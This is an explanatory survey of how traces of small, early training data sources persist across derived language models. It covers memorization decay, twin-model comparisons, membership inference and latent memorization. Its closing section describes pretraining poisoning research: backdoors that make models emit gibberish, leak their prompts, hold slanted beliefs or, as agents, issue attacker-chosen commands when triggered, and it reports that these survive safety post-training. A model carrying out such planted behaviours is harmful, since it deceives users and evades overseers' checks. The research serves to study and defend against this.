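# How small early-training data sources persist across generations of derived models

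## What is a model lineage, and what counts as persistence?

A language model is a large network of numerical weights that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. A model lineage is a chain or tree of language models in which each model after the first takes its weights or its training text from an earlier one. Many developers build on an existing model by fine-tuning it, training it further on new material, or using it to generate training text for another model. The question is whether a small body of text from early in one model's training still affects models several generations later. This matters to anyone who wants to know whether a copyrighted book, a private record or a set of maliciously planted documents has influenced a model whose developer never handled that material.

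The models of the Chinese company DeepSeek form a short lineage. DeepSeek trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). From it the company made R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the last rounds of training restarted from the V3-Base weights, so earlier trial versions contributed to R1 only through text they had written. DeepSeek published R1's weights, which anyone could then fine-tune. It also took six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families and trained them on 800,000 samples it had assembled while building R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists these models, which have between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights. DeepSeek says it made the base model for V3's successor, V3.1, by training the original V3 checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) on a further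 630 billion tokens and then another 209 billion.

Suppose an obscure website supplied a few thousand pages of the 14.8 trillion tokens. In that case, R1 and V3.1 both started from weights that those pages had helped to shape. The Llama students started from other weights and received only text generated by a model whose training included those pages.

### Stages of training and the learning rate

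Pretraining begins with random weights. The training program feeds in a batch of text, compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that came next, and nudges every weight in the direction that would have made those tokens more probable. It repeats this hundreds of thousands of times. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its training data along with its models, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens to pretrain its Olmo 3 models. Mid-training then used 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code and question answering, and a later stage on long documents used 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size.

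Post-training turns the result into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example responses. Preference training on pairs of better and worse answers often comes next, followed by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. "Mid-training" is the loosest of these terms. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it has no standard definition and uses it for any intermediate phase, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning.

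The name of a training stage does not reliably indicate what data it contains. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Their developers took conversations they had collected for post-training an earlier model, K2-V2, rewrote them as plain text, and added them to the new models' pretraining data.

How far a document moves the weights depends partly on the learning rate, the multiplier that sets the size of each nudge. Developers vary it over the run. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write out a common schedule, called warmup-stable-decay. The rate climbs from near zero to a maximum over a short warmup and stays there for most of the run. From step S until the last step T it then falls in a straight line:

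rate(t) = maximum × [ (1 − α) × (T − t) / (T − S) + α ]

Here α is the final rate as a fraction of the maximum, and developers usually set it between 0 and 0.1. With α at 0.1, the rate halfway through the decline is 55% of the maximum. This decline is called annealing. Other schedules, such as cosine, begin the decline right after warmup.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model trained on about 20 trillion tokens at a learning rate of 0.001 and then, after annealing, on another 1.58 trillion at 0.00001. Other things being equal, a document seen at the lower rate moved the weights about a hundredth as far as it would have at the higher one.

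A document's place in the run affects its trace in two opposite ways. The model takes large steps when it trains on an early document, but the long training that follows can overwrite the result. It takes small steps on a late document, but little training follows. A continuation can also raise the learning rate again. Halfway through pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model, its developers kept the weights, changed the data, and raised the learning rate back to its former peak over 1,000 steps.

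### Copied weights, generated text, and a look-alike

An influence can pass from one model to another through the weights. Fine-tuning and continued pretraining both start from a copy of the earlier model's weights. Fine-tuning then trains on a fairly small, targeted dataset, while continued pretraining keeps predicting the next token over a large new corpus. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion weights. Cursor continued that model's pretraining on a mix made up mostly of code, then applied reinforcement learning. Kimi K2.5's pretraining data is therefore part of Composer 2's training history, whether or not Cursor knows what it contains.

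Many people fine-tune a model without changing the copied weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and trains a small addition. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank (the width of B) is 16, the addition has 131,072 trainable numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W. The addition can mask what W does, but W itself is unchanged, so removing the addition restores the original model.

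Generated text is the other route. In distillation, a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs. The student can train on text the teacher wrote (hard labels), as the Qwen and Llama students did, or on the teacher's full probabilities for each next token (soft labels). If a teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.06 as the next word, a hard label normally contains only "Canberra", while a soft label contains both probabilities and those for every other token in the vocabulary. Soft labels therefore hold much more information about the teacher, but they require access to its probabilities. Cursor had that access because it was distilling Composer 2 into itself. It trained extra layers, which speed up the model, to match the probabilities of the main output layer.

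Generated text can make up a very large part of a model's training data. About 10 trillion of the tokens prepared for K2-Horizon are synthetic, and much of that text came from two models from other companies, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. Some inherited habits are easy to see in such text. When the K2 team had GPT-OSS write programming exercises, 73% of them ended with "Good luck!", and the team removed the phrase. This kind of filtering addresses habits that are visible in the text. A later section covers subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher's trait from data that do not express it.

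Researchers disagree on which route makes a model a descendant. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on the sharing site Hugging Face, counts a model as derived only if it takes another's weights, not if it merely shares architecture or code. By that definition, the Llama students descend from Llama and not from DeepSeek. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, use "lineage" for chains in which every generation starts as a fresh copy of one base model and only generated text passes down. The 7-billion-weight K2-Horizon copies the depth and width of Qwen3-8B but none of its weights, and it trained on text from Qwen3-32B, so it descends from Qwen only by the text route.

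These histories are not always trees, because a model can have more than one parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) gives each model other than the root exactly one parent, which suits repeated fine-tuning. But a distilled student has one parent for its weights and another for its data. The team behind the largest K2-Horizon made it by merging five separately trained specialists into a single set of weights.

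A third possibility is that the later model trains on the same source again, which can be mistaken for inheritance by either route. All the K2-Horizon models started from random weights, so they inherited none of K2-V2's. But their developers built the new corpus on the old one and reused its collection of mathematics problems. If K2-V2 and K2-Horizon made the same odd claim or reproduced the same passage, the shared data would be enough to explain it. Similarities between rival developers' models can have the same explanation. Ettinger and colleagues describe Olmo 3's pretraining data as largely the same types of sources that other open projects use.

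### Persistence as a difference from a twin

Resemblance between an ancestor and a descendant is therefore weak evidence of persistence. Persistence is a difference between the descendant and its counterfactual twin, a model with the same training except that the source is missing.

The definition grew out of research on memorization. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) trains many models on random subsets of a dataset, then calculates the difference in average performance on a given text between models trained with it and models trained without it. Averaging over many models reduces the effect of chance differences between training runs. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) estimates how performance on a text at step c would differ if training had not included that text at an earlier step g. In a lineage, step c may come long after the original run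 ended, in a model with a different name and owner.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the mid-training of a real model, the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2, and compared the result with the model the Allen Institute had released. The institute had also released the checkpoint from which mid-training started, the data, and the random seed that fixed the data's order. The researchers used the same text in the same order, except that they put new documents into 24,081 of the 12.2 million slots. The released model had trained on other text in those slots rather than skipping them, so the comparison doesn't strictly show the effect of adding the new documents alone. The researchers then put both models through identical post-training, which extends the comparison one step further down the lineage.

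Subtracting one model from the other is still not quite enough, because training on some scientific papers also makes other scientific papers more probable. The researchers therefore sorted candidate documents into matched pairs and tossed a coin to decide which of the two to insert. Writing L for a document's average log-probability per token, they computed for each pair

effect = [ L(inserted, treated model) − L(inserted, twin) ] − [ L(held out, treated model) − L(held out, twin) ]

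and averaged over the pairs. The second bracket takes away what the inserted document's subject alone would have done.

Few studies have a twin this close, partly because of the cost. Ettinger and colleagues put training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at rental prices. Most of that time went on pretraining, and training a twin without one early source would mean repeating nearly all of it. Researchers mostly use small models, insert their documents late in training, or follow a single link in a lineage.

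What the twin comparison measures can vary, and four sorts of difference come up in the literature.

- **Likelihood or recall of a text.** The descendant assigns the source's wording a higher probability than the twin does, or in the extreme case reproduces it word for word. A shift in probability can be real on average over thousands of documents and still be far too slight for the model to recite any of them.
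- **Visible behaviour.** The descendant shows a trait more often, such as a preference or a readiness to refuse requests. Vo and colleagues, whose trait is a fondness for owls, count how many answers to questions about animals mention one.
- **An internal representation without visible behaviour.** Vo and colleagues also give the same prompt to a descendant and to the untouched base model, subtract the two sets of internal activations (the numbers a network computes on its way to an answer), and measure how far the difference points in the direction typical of owl-loving models. It can point that way while the answers contain no owls. Such a reading shows that something is there, and it takes a further intervention to show that it can affect what the model does.
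- **A changed response to later training.** Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, consider a developer who pretrains and post-trains a model and a user who then fine-tunes it for something else. They measure the error on the post-training material twice, before and after the user's fine-tuning. Two models can score the same the first time and differently the second.

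A negative result on one of these is weak evidence that the others are absent. The last is the easiest to miss, because a tester would have to train the model further to find it.

### How small and how early

A source counts as small here if it makes up roughly 1% or less of the tokens a model was trained on. That share depends on the size of the full training history as well as the size of the source. For example, 500 million tokens, as much text as a few thousand books, are about 1% of a 49-billion-token history, a plausible size for a research model. They are 0.0125% of a 4-trillion-token history and would be 0.003% of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base. A result at the 1% share does not necessarily hold at the smaller ones.

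A source's share of the training data also depends on whether the denominator is one stage or the whole history. The documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted came to 67.3 million tokens, which is 0.135% of the 50-billion-token stage but under 0.002% of everything the model had trained on. Repetition counts too, since ten passes over a document use ten times its length in tokens.

"Early" is also relative. Those same documents arrived in the last 1.2% of the base model's training, which is late for the base model but early for any model later fine-tuned from it. Many sources also have no single date. The K2 team shuffled its web documents across the entire corpus, so pages from any large site appear from the first day of training to the last. Its largest model is a partial exception because the team replaced the data mixture after 7.05 trillion tokens. A source dropped at that point would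 have been followed by 8.05 trillion tokens of other text.

If a source is spread through the whole training run, a difference from the twin shows that the source matters, but not that its early appearances do, because the last copy may have appeared just before training ended. Testing early exposure requires models that differ only in the early part of training. Feng and colleagues come close by mixing some of the post-training data into one model's pretraining but not another's, then giving both the same post-training.

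## Does a model keep a trace of text it saw early in training?

Text seen early in training might leave a lasting trace because it influences everything the model learns afterwards, or later updates might overwrite it. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) contrasted these possibilities in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*. They defined a training procedure as having forgotten an example if, k steps after last using it, a given attack succeeds no more often than some rate α. The attack might be membership inference, which tries to tell whether a model was trained on a particular text. If half of the candidate texts were in the training data, guessing is right 50% of the time, so an attack that does no better than 50% has detected nothing. Because the definition depends on the attack, a text that counts as forgotten under one attack may still be detectable with a better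 one.

They trained a language model of 110 million weights on web text and partway through gave it one batch of canaries, which are strings of random tokens that occur nowhere else. Some canaries appeared once in the batch and others up to 100 times. The researchers then ranked each inserted canary's loss (the model's prediction error on it) among all the canaries they might have inserted:

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the inserted canary)

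Exposure rose to about 2, then fell back to 1, the level of random guessing, within 10,000 steps. The trace started much stronger in a speech-recognition model, where canaries repeated 20 times had an exposure of 14.0. Over the next 10,000 steps, their exposure fell to 5.6, which made them about 330 times harder to guess.

Traces of heavily repeated and unusual examples took longer to fade. So did traces of examples that an image classifier trained on just before a tenfold cut in its learning rate, because the later steps were too small to erase them quickly. The models were small, and random strings are not representative of web pages. But the experiment established the method that later work uses, which is to insert known text, stop inserting it, and measure how its trace decays.

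### Texts confined to one quarter of pretraining

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) applied the method to realistic text and larger models. They inserted passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies of invented people, court records, chat logs and benchmark questions. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and used the texts with zero copies as controls. They also removed 7,540 ordinary training documents that overlapped with the insertions, to keep the counts accurate. The insertions, including repeated copies, totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of a 100-billion-token training run.

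To test timing, they trained six models with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each. Two received the inserted texts only in the first or second half of training, and the other four received them in a single quarter. The model that received the texts only in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end of training. The model that received them only in the last quarter had memorized more than a model that received the same texts throughout training. Few experiments use a source that is both this small and this early. They tested the shortest possible link, from early in a model's pretraining to its own final checkpoint.

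Wei and colleagues scored the 256-copy texts on saved checkpoints at 2,000-step intervals over the 48,000-step run. In each of the four quarter-long versions, the likelihood of the Wikipedia passages rose while copies were being inserted, peaked when the insertions stopped, and then fell. A second measure, the model's preference for an inserted sentence over a paraphrase of it, followed the same pattern.

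Texts seen in the last quarter of training left the strongest trace, even though they moved the weights in smaller steps. The learning rate followed a cosine schedule from 0.0004 down to 0.00004 and had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by the time those texts appeared. For repeated text in this run, the amount of training that came afterwards mattered more than the size of the steps.

Whether a passage counts as "not memorized" depends on the measure. Wei and colleagues compared several measures and describe all of them as lower bounds on what a model has retained. Their 8-billion-weight model assigned significantly higher probability to Wikipedia passages with four copies in the training data than to the controls, but word-for-word reproduction showed no difference until 16 copies. Text from the first quarter of training could have left a trace too faint for any of these measures to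 detect.

A larger corpus also weakened the trace. When Wei and colleagues put the same insertions into a run of 500 billion tokens, the insertions' share of the corpus fell to 0.016%, and memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies. The number of copies alone is therefore a poor guide to what a model retains. Larger models memorized more readily, with the 8-billion-weight models needing fewer copies than the 1-billion-weight ones. The same insertions would make up about 0.0005% of DeepSeek-V3-Base's 14.8 trillion training tokens. That model is also far larger than any in Hubble, and the Hubble runs do not show whether its size or its larger corpus would have the greater effect.

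### Why the final checkpoint can hide forgetting

The OLMo 2 twin described earlier let Banaei and colleagues look for much fainter traces. They chose the inserted documents by coin toss from 7,814 pairs matched on source, length and difficulty. "Early" here means early in the 50-billion-token mid-training stage, which followed 4 trillion tokens of pretraining.

Their main results come from 4,832 pairs of scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, with one copy of each inserted document. A search of the model's earlier training data had found no overlap of 40 words or more with these texts. The effect is measured as an inserted document's gain in log-probability over the twin, minus its partner's gain. At the end of the stage, it averaged 0.0221 nats (natural-log units) per token, equivalent to making each token about 2.2% more probable.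 The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs.

Such a gain is far too small to make the model recite the text. If the model's average loss on a 1,000-token text is 2.5 nats per token, the text's total probability is e^−2500. The average effect of one exposure raises that to about e^−2478. This makes the text about 4 billion times more probable, but still far too unlikely for the model to produce by chance.

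The researchers then plotted this final effect against the time of insertion and found an almost flat line over the first 90% of the stage. Documents inserted early in that span were about as detectable at the end as documents inserted late. This does not mean that the model forgot nothing over 45 billion tokens, because the learning rate falls linearly to zero during this stage. A document inserted late has little training after it, but the model also trained on it at a lower learning rate. These two effects cannot be separated using a single checkpoint at the end.

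To separate them, Banaei and colleagues scored every document in both the treated model and the twin, using checkpoints saved every 1,000 updates. Each document's effect stayed at zero until it was inserted, then jumped and decayed. Both models were training on identical text by then, so the decay meant further training was overwriting the trace. The final column below is the product of the two before it.

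| Time of insertion (of 23,852 updates) | Peak effect, nats per token | Share left at the end | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | about 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | about 0.018 |

The early documents initially had four times as large an effect on the model as the late ones, but only 21% of that effect remained. The late documents kept most of their smaller effect, so the remaining effects happened to be about the same size. The 21% is an upper limit because the first checkpoint after an insertion came an average of 495 updates later and so missed the true peak.

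The cancellation depends on the learning-rate schedule. When the learning rate stays constant for a long stretch, as in the stable part of a warmup-stable-decay run, early text gets no larger steps than later text and has more training after it. Its trace should therefore end up fainter, as it did in Hubble. A later section describes a test of descent that looks for this kind of correlation between training order and likelihood.

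Over the whole experiment, documents kept 68% of their peak after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. Each update covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the last interval is roughly 25 to 34 billion tokens of further training. The curve may not hold for a page from the first week of a multi-trillion-token run, because the learning rate was falling throughout the experiment, which slowed the overwriting. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the 4-trillion-token pretraining that would have tested the longer interval.

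### Repetition, related text and the next stage of training

The trace grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. Banaei and colleagues measured this with scientific papers and found an average effect of 0.0232 nats per token for one copy, 0.0802 for four, 0.1593 for eight and 0.7258 for 32. At 32 copies, each token of the paper was about twice as probable as it would have been without them. The number of copies in a corpus can therefore matter more than when the model saw any one of them, and when copies are spread throughout training, each new one renews the trace.

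The treated model also got better at predicting documents that neither model had trained on. Scientific papers that the researchers never inserted gained 0.0421 nats per token, because about 90% of the inserted tokens came from other scientific papers. The gains were smaller for Wikipedia pages (0.0107) and StackExchange posts (0.0066). An inserted paper gained roughly 0.065, while its partner gained 0.042 without being inserted. Inserting the paper itself therefore accounts for only 0.023, and nearly two-thirds of the raw difference between the models came from other sources.

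Because of this spillover, a small source can leave a trace in how the model handles a whole subject, even when no single document stands out.

Banaei and colleagues also measured the trace in the next generation of models, after both models had gone through the official OLMo 2 post-training. SFT cut the average effect to 70% of its earlier value, preference training brought it back up to 90%, and reinforcement learning left it at 89%. Post-training as a whole therefore removed about a tenth of the trace, far less than the four-fifths or more that the rest of mid-training had removed from the earliest insertions.

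Post-training preserved the overall trace but partly changed which documents showed it. The correlation between a pair's effect before and after post-training was only 0.32. Detection became harder for StackExchange posts and slightly easier for scientific papers.

Continued pretraining, the other common way of building on copied weights, has been studied less carefully. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compares a model called Comma with DFM Decoder, which was made by training Comma further. When prompted with the openings of documents from Comma's training corpus, the Common Pile, Comma reproduced a span of at least 50 tokens from that corpus in 13.6% of its outputs and DFM Decoder did so in 11.4%. The decline may be small partly because a third of the new training mixture also came from the Common Pile, so DFM Decoder could have learned some of the text again. The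 study also tested an entire corpus, so it provides little evidence about whether traces of a small part of one persist.

### Why an average trace rarely identifies one document

An average over thousands of documents can be certain even when the result for each document is doubtful. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the difference within a pair averaged 0.0221, with a standard deviation of 0.0309. The values for the inserted documents had shifted slightly as a group but still overlapped heavily with those for the documents left out.

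Banaei and colleagues measured the overlap with a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of non-members, the documents the model did not train on. With the exact twin as a reference, which no outsider would have, that threshold caught 3.8% of members, or 8.8% after adjusting for how noisy each document's score was. Setting a separate threshold for each type of document helped most with short, formulaic texts. With the simpler score, these thresholds caught 52.0% of StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of scientific papers.

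Even a flagged document is usually innocent when members are rare. Suppose an auditor screens 100,000 documents, of which 0.2%, or 200, were in the training data:

- members caught: 200 × 0.038 = 7.6
- non-members wrongly flagged: 99,800 × 0.01 = 998
- precision: 7.6 / (7.6 + 998) ≈ 0.8%

More than 99 of every 100 flagged documents would be false alarms. If members made up half of the candidates, the same test would be right about 79% of the time. So the strength of an accusation depends heavily on how plausible it was before the test.

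Most outsiders would not have a reference model. Researchers often summarize an attack by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, where 0.5 is chance. The twin gave an AUC of 0.767. The model's own likelihood gave 0.519, since it mostly measures how predictable a document is. In Hubble's 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens, a loss-based attack was similarly weak for book passages inserted once, with an AUC of 0.54, but reached 0.73 for those with 16 copies and 1.0 for those with 256.

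A collection of documents is much easier to detect than any one of them. The total effect grows with the number of pairs n, while the random variation grows only with its square root. The mean difference was 0.71 standard deviations. For a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the standard formula gives

n ≈ [ (1.645 + 0.842) / 0.71 ]² ≈ 12.3

or 13 matched pairs. The two numbers in the numerator come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Replacing the exact twin with a model that had trained on the same data in a different order raised the requirement only to 14 pairs. With the published checkpoint from before mid-training, which anyone can download, it rose to 87.

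These figures depend on using comparison documents of the same kind. When Banaei and colleagues used StackExchange posts as the comparison for 13 scientific papers that they had never inserted, the test wrongly classified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Spillover from other papers had shifted all 13 in the same direction, and adding more papers would not have corrected the error.

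### Forgotten text that comes back

Some individual texts don't follow the steady pattern of forgetting described so far. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) followed sequences that two open models, Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, saw early in training. The sequences appeared only once and were too irregular to compress well. Each was 96 tokens long, a negligible share of Pythia's 300 billion training tokens. The researchers gave the model the first 32 tokens and counted the edits needed to turn its continuation into the true next 64.

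The count rose and fell between checkpoints with no overall trend. A model failed to reproduce some sequences at step 10,000 but reproduced them almost word for word by step 19,000, without having trained on them again. Duan and colleagues call this latent memorization. They proposed that the memory had been in the weights all along, and that further training affected it much as random noise would.

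To test the idea, they made 200 copies of the checkpoint from step 10,000 and added a little random noise to every weight of each copy. They selected sequences for which the model's continuation was more than 50 edits from the true text at that point but fewer than 10 at some time in the next 10,000 steps. For each sequence, they kept the best continuation from any of the noisy copies. These came about as close to the true text as the later checkpoint's continuations. Noise did not recover sequences that the model never memorized or had not yet seen, and drawing 200 random continuations from the unaltered model did not recover the latent sequences. The latent sequences also had unusually low loss, so they could be detected even when the model did not reproduce them.

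This may not apply to much early text. The great majority of sequences seen only once were never memorized, and the researchers picked the latent ones because they surfaced later. Two of the printed examples, a chat bot's stock message and a website disclaimer, are kinds of text that recur with small changes. The researchers excluded sequences that shared a run of 30 tokens with other training text, but a sequence with looser variants would pass that filter, and later training on those variants might explain why it reappeared. The unseen sequences are an imperfect control for this, because the researchers did not select them for surfacing later.

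Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found direct evidence that related text can have this effect. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion weights) on Wikipedia articles with real email addresses inserted once each. They saved a checkpoint after every tenth of training and gave each checkpoint 25,000 short prompts from the web. Many addresses that the model did not produce soon after training on them appeared in its output at a later checkpoint. The researchers call this assisted memorization. Some addresses that the model had stopped producing also reappeared.

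The delay depended on the content of the later training text, not simply on the time the model needed to absorb an address. Borkar and colleagues identified 177 cases of assisted memorization, removed from the intervening data any text that contained the names in those addresses, and repeated that part of the training. All but 10 of the addresses stopped appearing. In a separate check on four addresses, they replaced the original training data with fresh data, and the address became extractable in only about 36% of trials.

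The addresses and the later text in this fine-tuning experiment belonged to the same small dataset, so the result doesn't show that an address from the first weeks of pretraining would come back years later in somebody else's fine-tuned model. But it weakens the advice Wei and colleagues draw from Hubble, to put sensitive data early so that the model forgets it. A developer who follows that advice and finds nothing in the final checkpoint hasn't tested the different weights of a descendant trained on similar names.

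Removing the later text also doesn't rule out that the model guessed the address rather than remembered it. An address such as firstname.lastname at a common domain is partly guessable, and new text about the same name makes it more so. Showing that the old exposure was necessary would require an otherwise identical model that trained on the later text but never on the address.

### Erased, or only hard to elicit?

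If a model fails to reproduce a text when prompted, that is only weak evidence that it has forgotten the text. Each biography in Hubble contained a long random identifier. Models could complete the identifier when the prompt included the rest of the biography, but when given only the person's name, they continued with something generic. Testing with only the name would therefore have missed identifiers that the models had retained.

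The decline in the OLMo 2 experiment is harder to explain this way. Banaei and colleagues gave the model the document itself and measured the probability of every token, so their result did not depend on finding the right prompt. By that measure, most of the early trace was gone. The weights could still hold something that these probabilities do not reveal, but for an ordinary document seen once, the better explanation is that later training overwrote the trace.

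Why some rare texts escape it is a question that Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, examined in the Pythia models. They broke down the effect of each part of a training update on the loss for a given text:

change in loss = −(sensitivity) × (size of the update) × (alignment)

Sensitivity is how strongly the loss on that text changes when the weights change. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction in weight space that makes the text more probable. It is positive when the update raises the text's probability, negative when it lowers it, and zero when the two directions are at right angles.

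For memorized texts with more than five copies, updates from the rest of the training data were negatively aligned with the text, and increasingly so as training went on. Those updates kept weakening the model's memory of the text, and each new copy restored it. This fits the results from Hubble, where even texts with 256 copies faded once the copies stopped. For memorized texts with five copies or fewer, the alignment stayed near zero, so later training had little effect on them. The models also responded more strongly to these texts when they appeared in training than to texts they did not memorize.

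Memorization often began very early. In Pythia-1B, the loss on the rare memorized texts had separated from that of comparable controls by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Eichin and colleagues started with texts that the finished model could recite, so this result does not show that early exposure was sufficient for memorization. They used 32 texts per group and simulated the updates at saved checkpoints. Both the memorized texts and the controls had near-zero alignment with other data, so a lack of interference cannot by itself explain why a text lasts.

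In a strict sense, training may never erase anything. Jagielski and colleagues considered an attacker who knows the entire training set and the order of the batches, and who can therefore replay the training with and without an example and check which result matches the model. On a small image classifier this worked 97% of the time, even after 95 further passes through the data. The weights trained with the example never became identical to those trained without it. Examples looked forgotten because less informed attackers were uncertain about the rest of the training.

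They also proved a result for a much simpler learning problem, estimating the average of normally distributed data by gradient descent on random samples. Take two runs that differ only in their first example, v in one and −v in the other. After k further steps, a standard measure of how well anyone could tell the resulting models apart is at most proportional to

vᵀΣ⁻¹v / k

where Σ is the covariance of the data. The numerator is large when v is unusual. The limit shrinks as training continues but never reaches zero, so the trace becomes harder to detect without any moment at which it disappears.

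Language models are more complex, and an early difference may not fade so smoothly as they train. Jagielski and colleagues constructed a clustering problem in which a single outlier moves the algorithm to a different solution, where it stays no matter how much data follows. No comparable effect is known for a single document in a language model. The possibility matters because a document could then leave a trace by changing how the model develops, even if the model retains none of its wording.

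Fine-tuning two of the Hubble models on related material could show whether early text was erased or the tests just failed to elicit it. One model was trained on the inserted texts only in the first quarter of pretraining, and the other was trained without them. If, after fine-tuning, the first model reproduced the texts sooner or more often than the second, the early exposure must have left a trace that the tests at the end of pretraining missed.

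## Do behaviours planted by a little pretraining data survive post-training?

In the OLMo 2 experiment, post-training removed only about a tenth of the faint likelihood traces that single documents had left. Behaviour is a harder test of persistence, because post-training is meant to change how a model behaves. Much of the evidence comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker slips documents into the training data to make a model misbehave. Most of these experiments plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue, the trigger. An ordinary model would not be expected to react to the trigger, so the influence of a few documents is easy to recognize.

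### Backdoors in finished chatbots and agents

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports the first test that went from pretraining to a finished chatbot. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each. Planted documents, inserted at random positions, made up 0.1% of the tokens. They then applied SFT and preference training with ordinary helpfulness and safety data.

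Three of the four behaviours they planted were persistent:

- **Gibberish.** Poisoned models answered up to 100% of triggered prompts with gibberish. Without the trigger, they were indistinguishable from clean models.
- **Leaking the prompt.** On seeing the trigger, the model repeated its own instructions. Poisoned models with more than 1 billion weights leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written extraction attack.
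- **False or slanted beliefs.** This behaviour had no trigger. The models favoured one product over a rival, or the wrong answer to a factual comparison, even when the test questions used new wording.

The fourth behaviour, compliance with harmful requests, did not measurably survive. A safety classifier showed no consistent difference between poisoned and clean models. But the trigger still changed the answers, often into incoherent text, so post-training had not removed all of the documents' effects. In earlier work, safety training failed to remove backdoors, but Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers had planted those backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data.

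Zhang and colleagues also repeated the gibberish experiment with fewer documents. The effect was still clear after post-training when the planted text made up 0.001% of the data, or one million tokens.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, issuing a computer command of the attacker's choosing, and added reinforcement learning to the post-training. They again pretrained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted at random positions. Post-training on clean data then produced agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. One trigger for the planted behaviour was a string that does not occur in ordinary text, and the other was a kind of file path that could appear naturally in a user's request.

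The table shows how many triggered prompts produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, after all post-training.

| Model size (weights) | Naturally occurring trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are much higher than the rate for a single attempt. If every prompt had the same chance p of producing the command each time, then

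1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927

gives p ≈ 0.08. If some prompts were likelier than others to produce it, the average would be higher than 8%. Clean models never produced the command, and poisoned models did so in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger. Their scores on ordinary tasks gave no sign of the backdoor.

The behaviour barely changed between the stages of post-training. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the naturally occurring trigger, the rate was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate was low straight after pretraining because the base model had not yet learned the chat format that the test used. Clean SFT data taught it the format, and the planted behaviour appeared. Testing only the base model would have badly underestimated how often the models derived from it show the behaviour.

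### A fixed number of documents

In a training run of 14.8 trillion tokens, a 0.1% share would be 14.8 billion tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the amount of text needed to plant a behaviour grows with the corpus. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, half of them on about 20 tokens per weight and the rest on half or double that. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model produce gibberish at random through the data.

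The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. More clean text should dilute the planted documents, but larger models also learn from fewer examples, and the two effects may roughly cancel.

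Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of 8 billion weights, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. They fitted a formula for the success rate:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of fine-tuning examples and β is the number of planted ones. With 30 planted examples, raising n from 1,000 to 100,000 lowers the predicted rate only from about 80% to 76%. Other formulas could fit the same results, so this one describes the tested range but is a poor guide beyond it.

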